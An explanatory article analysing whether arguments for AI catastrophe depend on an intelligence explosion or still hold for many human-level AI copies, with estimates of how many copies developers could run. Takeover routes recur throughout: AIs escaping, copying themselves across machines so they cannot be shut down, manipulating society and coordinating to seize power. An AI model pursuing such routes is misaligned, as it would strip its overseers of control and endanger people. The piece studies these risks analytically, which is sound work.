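# Do AI Risk Arguments Need Rapid Self-Improvement, or Do They Hold at Human-Level Capability?

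## What the dispute is about

Researchers who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how capable it would have to be. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared two answers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes.

One answer, which Karnofsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that becomes far more capable than people. It researches how to build better AI, and the resulting system can hack software across the world, manipulate human psychology, make plans no human could think of and develop weapons that overpower human militaries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, has the same kind of system in mind in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes that AI as general as human intelligence "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning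 speed".

Karnofsky's own answer doesn't depend on such an AI. He supposes a system that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates that the computing power used to build it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. He argues that people would worry if a population of that size on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet, so they should worry about the copies too.

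If catastrophe requires rapid self-improvement, showing that AI will not improve itself rapidly would be enough to stop worrying, but it would settle much less if large numbers of human-level AI systems could also cause a catastrophe.

### Models, weights and copies

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step until the model's answers are good. Anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once, and every copy starts with the same abilities. Unlike an employer who has found one excellent engineer, a developer who has trained one excellent system can have thousands of copies within hours. Language models read and write in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so a token count is a rough measure of how much the copies produce.

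Training an AI model takes far more computing power, or compute, than running a copy of it. Karnofsky compares the difference to that between what Microsoft spent developing Windows and what it costs one person to run Windows at home. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the model. The developer of the first system to match a capable professional could therefore have a workforce of copies from the start.

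The effective workforce of a set of AI copies is the number of human workers whose output the copies would match on the tasks they can do, which may differ from the number of copies. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the effective workforces of the leading American AI companies would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, as the companies automated their own research.

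Many of the arguments also need a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A system does not need much intelligence to produce unintended results. In one well-known case, a search program was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, on a configurable circuit board. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a repeating signal from nearby computers. A takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, would require a misaligned AI with far more reach. In his essay, Karnofsky leaves open why AIs would attempt one. He assumes that they would and that copies would cooperate, and asks only whether they could succeed.

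### A loop, a fast loop and superhuman ability

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for rapid self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to make another invention, Good added, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

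Three years before, Good (1962) had started the process at a lower level of ability. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In this version, a machine as capable as a very gifted researcher is enough to start the process, and superhuman ability comes only at the end, if at all.

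Both versions involve a loop now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones. In the *Harvard Gazette*'s *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, described it as a line of descent, in which an AI produces a child and the child produces its own.

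The loop can be slow or fast. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint in September 2026 that something like it has been going on for years, since researchers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in their *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the result is an intelligence explosion only "if the pace of this process increases". Rapid self-improvement means a loop fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less, and an intelligence explosion is the resulting dramatic acceleration. A given loop could also fade out, and whether it becomes this fast depends on how much progress extra research labour produces and how long each round takes.

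Superhuman ability does not require self-improvement. Chess programs beat every human player without having designed a successor, and human researchers could in principle push general AI past human level without a real self-improvement loop. Nor does thinking faster necessarily make a system more capable. Everitt and his co-authors report the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. They do not find this conclusive, because an AI might come to represent problems better as well as think faster, and because an AI that did a millennium of mental work in a day would be very hard to control, whatever its other abilities.

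Even Karnofsky's scenario includes a feedback loop. His human-level AIs could research how to use compute more efficiently, which would let more of them run on the same chips, and the larger population could do more of the same research. This loop increases the number of AIs without requiring any of them to become smarter.

Writers on AI risk have often combined claims about human-level AI, the speed of later progress, and the level of capability it reaches. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A reader who finds the speed implausible can easily conclude that such systems are implausible too, or that human-level AI could do no harm.

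### How the opposing argument developed

The idea that machines might take over is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the takeover idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually "to take control". Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959 and named it in 1965. From 2000, Yudkowsky made a fast explosion the usual version. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes his "default scenario" as an AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent. By 2008, researchers had a comic-book word for this, "foom" (Der Spiegel, 2026).

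The machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna objected to this narrowing in a short post, *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). She complained that sceptics kept arguing there was little to worry about because an explosion sounded like science fiction. She thought an explosion fairly likely, but would have expected general AI to threaten humanity's existence even if she knew an explosion was impossible. She argued, among other reasons, that developers have every incentive to keep increasing capability, that a system with almost any goal has some use for more computers, and that a general AI on the Internet could copy itself onto thousands of machines and become very hard to shut down. She added that governments and universities respond slowly and might not keep up with an AI that took months or even years to pass human level.

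She still expects AI to become more intelligent than people in important ways, only more gradually. So does AlexMennen (2017) in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*. An explosion starts when an AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, while a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else, starts when an AI is sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way in the world. Mennen saw no strong reason to think the explosion had to come first. An AI might find a weakness that no human would think of, or might hold back from building a successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals.

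Mennen conceded that such an AI would have a smaller lead over people and be more likely to fail, so attempts to contain it would be more likely to succeed. Mennen's argument for this order of events relied partly on the observation that AIs could not yet program AIs well and might turn out to be unusually bad at it. That part of the argument has held up poorly. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

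Others made the same separation in passing. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2018 that AGI might cause serious trouble without an intelligence explosion, through manipulation of society, new kinds of warfare or shifts in power. Karnofsky went further in 2022, writing that the danger does not depend on "superintelligence" either, because AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and command more resources. In 2023 Wiblin and Harris brought the claim to a wider audience with an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on how AIs might take over "even if they're no smarter than humans".

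### What people now mean by self-improvement

Krakovna's complaint still applies ten years later. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the case for existential risk. He argues that two widely read works of 2025 rest on the same chain of reasoning, from explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and he tries to refute each step. He writes that no system had improved itself in a sustained and open-ended way, that attempts levelled off after a cycle or two, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance in how models work. Even if he is right about all of this, Krakovna's slow route past human level and Karnofsky's route by numbers would still be open. El Louadi's own list of observable dangers includes the concentration of power in a few companies, which doesn't require an explosion either.

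The pace of AI progress also matters in the wider debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Across all the topics in the study, speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, a high share in a field where one term can mean several things.

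AI companies also define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic defines it as an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable. That same month, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) used the term for a situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and reported early signs of it in existing systems. El Louadi's statement that nobody has observed recursive self-improvement is therefore true under Anthropic's definition but false under OpenAI's.

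The use of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) distinguished progress toward RSI from "rapid RSI" and "full RSI". It said that rapid RSI was not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that OpenAI did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the current pace of progress could continue "into recursive self-improvement", which suggests that RSI was still in the future.

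Some definitions of AI self-improvement depend on how much of the work people still do, and others on how fast AI progresses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was forecasting autonomy when he put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) ran the forecast under the headline "Intelligence explosion", although Clark also expected progress to speed up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own danger thresholds concern the pace of progress. According to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's most serious threshold is a fivefold acceleration of progress between model generations, sustained for several months, while Anthropic uses a twofold one. The post argues that OpenAI's threshold is hard to measure because OpenAI never defines an improvement of one generation.

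Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose a version of the self-improvement loop that deliberately keeps people involved. They want developers to aim for AIs that are better at doing research with human scientists. They think this is safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself alone, but they still aim for abilities beyond the human level.

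AI systems in December 2026 do not neatly match either side's picture. In March 2024 the best Claude model could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, by which the company means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In parts of mathematics AI has surpassed everyone. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language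 in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Karnofsky's picture amounts to a human-level assumption, under which no single copy does better work than a capable professional working remotely from a computer. That assumption underestimates AI in 2026 at mathematics and still overestimates it at deciding which research is worth doing.

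## How to test an argument at human-level capability

Writers on AI catastrophe often take superhuman ability for granted without checking whether their conclusions need it. The human-level assumption gives them a way to check, in four steps:

1. Write the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, and say how bad an outcome the conclusion describes.
2. Mark each premise that depends on what AI can do, and note whether it needs a level of ability, a number of systems, a speed or a rate of improvement.
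3. Wherever a premise needs superhuman ability, substitute the human-level assumption.
4. Work out what still follows. Either the conclusion stands, a weaker conclusion stands, or the argument fails.

Marking which premises depend on superhuman ability takes the most care. Suppose someone says that AI could break into every power company in a country within a week. This premise requires superhuman ability if it means that AI would find flaws no human expert could find. But ten thousand copies working as ordinary security testers might get the same result, and so might a few hundred very fast ones. Assuming human-level capability rules out only the first version, and the number and speed of copies need separate estimates. A premise about the rate of improvement is compatible with human-level capability if the improvement makes copies cheaper, faster or more numerous without making any one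 of them better than a professional.

Some premises depend on an AI's access rather than its intelligence. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war using ordinary human intelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a similar point more formally by separating intelligence from control, meaning the actions that a system's permissions, tools and physical access allow. A system with enough control can do great damage while understanding very little. Substituting a human-level system doesn't affect premises like these, but whoever makes the argument still has to explain why people would give an AI that much access.

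An argument needs to specify how bad its predicted outcome is, because otherwise readers can't tell whether its conclusion has weakened. Sotala contrasts a decisive strategic advantage with a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global disaster with ten million or more deaths. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks rapid self-improvement improbable and welcomes arguments that do without it, but warns that they are harder to defend. Slower progress gives rivals and governments time to react, so a single AI is less likely to dominate everyone. Less powerful systems may also lack the means to destroy humanity. Thorstad notes growing agreement that even an attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. And the further away the danger is, the harder it is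 to show that people should act now. An argument for extinction may therefore support only the conclusion that millions would die, once human-level AI replaces rapid self-improvement in its premises.

### Good's argument as an example

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt I. J. Good's 1965 argument as a series of premises. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than any person.
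2. Designing machines takes intelligence, so this machine will be able to design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
3. Each new machine will do the same in turn.
4. Therefore machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

Premises 1 and 2 each require a certain level of ability. People built the machine and it is a better designer than they are, so it can build a machine better than any they could build, and therefore better than itself. Premise 3 requires a certain rate of improvement. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and describes one way it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%,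 and so on, the improvements never stop, but their total never exceeds about 21%.

Now suppose the machine only matches a capable professional. It can design machines about as well as its builders, who have just managed to build their equal. Premise 2 gives no reason to expect it to do better, so the intelligence explosion no longer follows. But developers could run many copies of the machine. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed this possibility in 1985, and calls it a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. Good's argument then supports a weaker conclusion, that AI research gains a large new workforce, but it doesn't establish how far that workforce could advance AI.

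In a related argument, AIs as capable as people work on making computers faster. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked obsolete. If speed doubles with every two years of work, the AIs need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so the AIs never become smarter and the substitution does not change the argument. Its weak point is the rate of improvement. Thorstad cites economists who found that the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

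### Which human?

Whether Good's argument passes the test depends on the definition of "human-level". Chalmers counts an AI as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person. Average people do not know how to design AI systems or find flaws in an operating system, so Good's argument and many others would fail for an AI that only just met this standard. Those failures would show very little about AI risk. Everitt and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a system that "equals or exceeds" human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. That definition does not suit the test either, because it includes superhuman systems.

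One could instead call a system human-level if it matches the best expert in each field. For everything such a system can do, some person can do it too, but nobody can do all of it. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. A system with expert skill in every field would combine the abilities of a hospital, a law firm and a physics department in one mind. It could notice that a result in one field solves a problem in another without specialists from the two fields having to talk to each other. A writer who starts from this definition has already assumed superhuman ability, perhaps without noticing.

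The capable professional working remotely falls between these two. Such a person can write code, do research, send emails, move money and hire others to do physical work, but cannot personally run a laboratory experiment. Breadth is still a problem, because language models know something about nearly every field, and a copy that was merely competent in all of them would have a wider range than any living person. One useful check is whether a team of ordinary specialists could do the same job. If they could, the breadth mostly reduces the need for coordination, and the premise depends on having enough workers. If the job requires one mind that holds all the fields together, the premise depends on superhuman ability, which the substitution removes.

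### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Deciding whether a premise needs superintelligence is difficult because Bostrom uses the word for three things in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for an online reading group, describes all three. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice can't.

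Speed and numbers suit different tasks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the Internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Collectives do best when they can divide the work, but even then, more workers may not bring much more progress. One member of the reading group argued from an unpublished count that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that a thousand times as many researchers would make a thousand times as much progress.

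The human-level assumption rules out quality superintelligence but allows speed and collective superintelligence, so part of the dispute is about what "superintelligence" means. Bostrom compares collectives with today's organisations, so no current company or government qualifies, but several hundred million professional-level copies that worked together well might. Karnofsky says the danger does not depend on superintelligence. A reader of Bostrom could answer that Karnofsky has described one, even if the two agree completely about what the copies could do. Apart from the definition, they could still disagree about whether so many copies would coordinate and whether some tasks are beyond any number of ordinary minds.

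Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so all three could do the same things in the long run. A simulation by Luuk offers some support for treating higher intelligence as a way of saving time. In the model, an AI chooses ideas and tests them, and every test takes the same time regardless of the AI's intelligence. An AI of intelligence β chooses a useful idea with probability β and otherwise chooses at random from ideas of which a fraction r are useful, so its chance of success on each try is β + (1 − β)r. The ratio between two AIs' chances can't exceed the ratio between their values of β, however rare useful ideas become. Luuk compared an AI at 0.9 with one at 0.1, where the limit is nine, and the smarter AI finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times faster across six scenarios.

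If real research worked as it does in Luuk's model, replacing a brilliant system with an ordinary one would mostly slow the work down, and extra copies might make up some of the delay. But in that model even a dim AI eventually finds every useful idea, whereas Walsh's dog would never play good chess, however fast it thought. If a path to catastrophe includes a step that is similarly out of reach for a human-level system, more copies won't help, and the argument fails at human level.

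### Uneven abilities

The human-level assumption is unrealistic because AI does not have a single level of ability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 puts AI ahead of people in parts of mathematics. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They think AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general.

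A system that was human-level in every ability also probably wouldn't stay there. Chalmers argues that developers who reach human level with a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, will soon go past it.

Assuming that AI stays at human level is useful in the same way as a bank stress test. A regulator can test whether a bank would survive a deep recession without predicting one, and we can test whether an argument for AI risk holds under conditions that are hard on it. If it does, sceptics can't dismiss it by saying that superintelligence is impossible or a long way off. If it fails, the danger may still be real, but only after AI has passed human level. An argument that passes this test may still fail for more capable AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that greater capability may also strengthen safeguards, since the people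 defending against AI can use it too.

Unevenness in AI's abilities matters most when an argument depends on one or two skills. Sotala suggests looking for the "crucial capabilities" an AI would need to take over, and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI with only the skills needed for a takeover would be as worrying as a superintelligence. Chalmers restated even the intelligence explosion argument using a narrower ability instead of intelligence, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. It is therefore better to name the skill when marking a premise than to write "capability". Where AI already outperforms professionals at that skill, the human-level version of the premise understates what AI can do, so it is worth recording the result both with and without the human-level substitution.

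### Splitting the case into separate paths

Critics sometimes treat the case for AI risk as a chain of steps that must all happen, such as an AI escaping, gaining power and avoiding detection. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this kind of model conjunctive. Disaster requires several conditions at once, so it can't be more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. For example, six independent steps with an 80% chance each give a 26% chance of disaster if all six must happen, while four independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 34% chance if any one is enough.

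Engineers represent both patterns in a fault tree. They put the disaster at the top and its possible causes underneath, connected by AND gates, where all the causes must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a nuclear reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

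Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
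- people fail to give the AI safe goals;
- the AI does not develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting.

Under the human-level assumption, the condition that superintelligence is possible never holds, so the AND gate is not satisfied and the tree has no path to catastrophe. Barrett and Baum chose the scenario in the tree because it had received so much attention, and they acknowledged that other scenarios might also do great harm.

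*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over people, any one of which might be enough. Marking them as described above shows how differently they depend on capability.

| Route | How AI gains power | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Computers improve faster than software, so whoever finds the right algorithm can immediately run thousands or millions of AIs | Number, perhaps speed |
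| Speed explosion | AIs design faster computers, then use them to design still faster ones | Speed and a rate of improvement |
| Intelligence explosion | AIs design smarter AIs, which do the same | Level and a rate of improvement |
| Gradual shift of power | Employers replace people with cheaper AIs until AI runs much of society | Access, with roughly human ability |

The human-level assumption rules out only the intelligence explosion. The other routes may still fail, but showing that requires separate objections. Sotala also notes that the routes can combine, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice.

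In his 2018 post, Sotala extends the list to the ways an AI could come to act on its own. It might escape, but its developers might also release it for profit, or keep it confined and follow its advice because it has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The last case requires no hacking. Luuk split the argument for a fast takeoff into six conditions and found that most of them depend on how quickly an AI gains knowledge or control, so intelligence alone would not be enough.

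Dividing the case into paths makes it easier to test but does not make any path likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence of serious harm is not yet evidence of extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They reject the claim that only superintelligence is dangerous, because specialised skills, wide deployment and people's dependence on AI can also create large risks. But they say this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe.

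The list of paths will also be incomplete. Fault trees work well for reactors because engineers can say in advance how the parts might fail. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI, particularly for language models working in open-ended environments, because the models' mistakes can be hard to spot and their reasoning is opaque. Even if every known path failed at human level, there could be another that nobody had thought of.

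## Estimating how many copies could run

Karnofsky's argument and several of Sotala's routes depend on a developer being able to run large numbers of AI systems. A developer pays to train a model only once and can then use the same chips for inference, which means running the trained model.

Training and inference both consist of floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A given amount of training compute therefore converts directly into running time:

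- Total running time of all copies = training compute ÷ compute one copy uses per second

Another method ignores training and starts from the number of tokens a developer's chips can produce:

- Effective workforce = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per worker-day

Tokens per worker-day is the number of tokens a model uses to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. Nobody knows this number well, and most of the disagreement between published estimates comes from it or from its equivalent in the other formula, the running cost of a copy.

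### Counting from training compute

For his estimate on Cold Takes, Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run an AI capable of transforming the economy. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running one copy:

- 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time
- 10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 31.5 million seconds in a year ≈ 300 million years

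So the training compute would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Running copies would not use up the chips, so if training had taken three months, which Chan and colleagues give as a current length for the largest runs, the same chips could run about 1.3 billion copies at once for as long as the developer kept them on.

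Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training compute, his estimate falls to 30 million copies. But he chose his inputs to describe AI that arrives early, around 2036, and says her central estimates would give more copies overall, since they also imply much more training compute. Oddly, this means that the more compute it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies its developer can run on the first day.

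The estimate is smaller for existing models. The largest training run in the key figures of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed, and it would run only about 160,000 copies for a year at his figure for the compute each copy uses. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years at that pace, which may not last. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that the world would have to build computing capacity faster for scaling to continue, when spending on it was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

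### Counting from tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the token method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with its model GPT-5. It estimated daily token production in two ways:

- From the chips. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit, and used about 480,000 of them for inference. In practice chips reach only a fraction of their peak speed, and Epoch AI allowed for 5% to 30%. That left about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
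- From usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and software that calls the model directly might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models were reportedly processing a little over 30 trillion a day that summer, so the figure is at least plausible.

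Epoch AI also estimated tokens per worker-day in two ways, and the results were much further apart. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may not accomplish as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, from a study by METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which would give OpenAI 2.4 to 24 million workers.

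Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, which reflects how uncertain the inputs are.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues applied the same method to AI researchers. They started from 10¹³ tokens a day for OpenAI, and took their figure for a researcher's day from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours:

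- 10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

If tokens per researcher-day were ten times higher or lower, the estimate would range from 2 million to 200 million. The benchmark figure is weak evidence here because it measures how much the models wrote in the time available, and a model might need to write far more to match an expert's results. Chan and colleagues also assume that AI at the level of a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

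### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's median implies that a worker-day takes about 2.7 million tokens (19 trillion divided by 7 million). Chan and colleagues use 500,000, so each AI researcher in their estimate needs less than a fifth as many tokens. Although they start with about half as many tokens, their central estimate is about three times higher.

Karnofsky's estimate is higher still, even though he assumed each copy needs more compute, because he imagined a developer in the 2030s with thousands of times more training compute. A GPT-5 worker that used 2.7 million tokens in eight hours would use 94 a second. At Epoch AI's estimate of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that takes between 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, while Karnofsky assumed 10¹⁴.

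The two formulas roughly agree if they assume the same compute per copy. To produce tokens at the speed of human thought, about eight a second, GPT-5 would need between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Grok 4's training compute would be enough to run 3 to 19 million such copies for a year, but only if inference used the chips as efficiently as training did. That range includes Epoch AI's figure of 7 million, but both calculations rely on the same guess about the FLOP needed for each token, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

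Some older estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, on the theory that a machine able to do what a person does might need about as much. Epoch AI uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, which matches Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run such a machine. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would then support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is actually 70. Even that overstates the gap, because the brain calculation assumes that every brain runs for 24 hours a day, while the token method counts eight-hour days. On an eight-hour basis, the same compute supports about 350,000 workers, which is a twentieth of 7 million and just under the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

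The brain figure is very uncertain, and GPT-5 already does many professional tasks with far less compute, though it is not a human-level worker. If reliable professional work across every remote job needs roughly as much compute as the brain, hundreds of thousands of copies could run at first.

### What changed in 2026

The world's capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew about 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Peak computing power, measured in low-precision arithmetic, grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because agents depend heavily on memory. Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already stored and about 1,000 new ones to process. By that measure,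 one Nvidia GB300 chip can serve as many requests as eight of the older H200s.

The 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers would rise to about 32 million if OpenAI's capacity had grown as fast as the world's and a GPT-5 worker still needed the same number of tokens. Scaling the estimate only by OpenAI's chips would give about 11 million, since Epoch AI put the company's computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, up from the 1.1 million used in the original estimate.

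The 4.6-fold figure is based on the chips' predicted output. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade press article on Li's analysis. The article also reports that Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the move to the current generation of Nvidia chips was an unusually big step. The next generation should offer a gain of about 2.2 times per chip, compared with eight times for the last one. Growth in raw computing power has already slowed since 2023. According to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

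The price of AI work has fallen even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. On Roodman's trend, the money that paid for 7 million GPT-5 workers in October 2025 would have paid for about 90 million workers of the same ability a year later.

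Multiplying this 13-fold fall in prices by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would count some progress twice, since better chips are one reason prices fell. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports one explanation from the study, that a new capability sells at a premium until rivals catch up, so part of the fall may be due to shrinking profit margins rather than lower costs. Developers also train models for well-known benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their usefulness at work. Prices also fall more slowly over time, from about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% after two years.

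For the human-level assumption, the fall in price matters mostly after human-level AI arrives. The first system to match a capable professional will probably be the most expensive model of its day, and the price of using the most advanced models has been rising, by a factor of 3 to 18 each year according to Gundlach and colleagues. The developer might afford relatively few copies at first and, as the price falls, more than ten times as many a year later.

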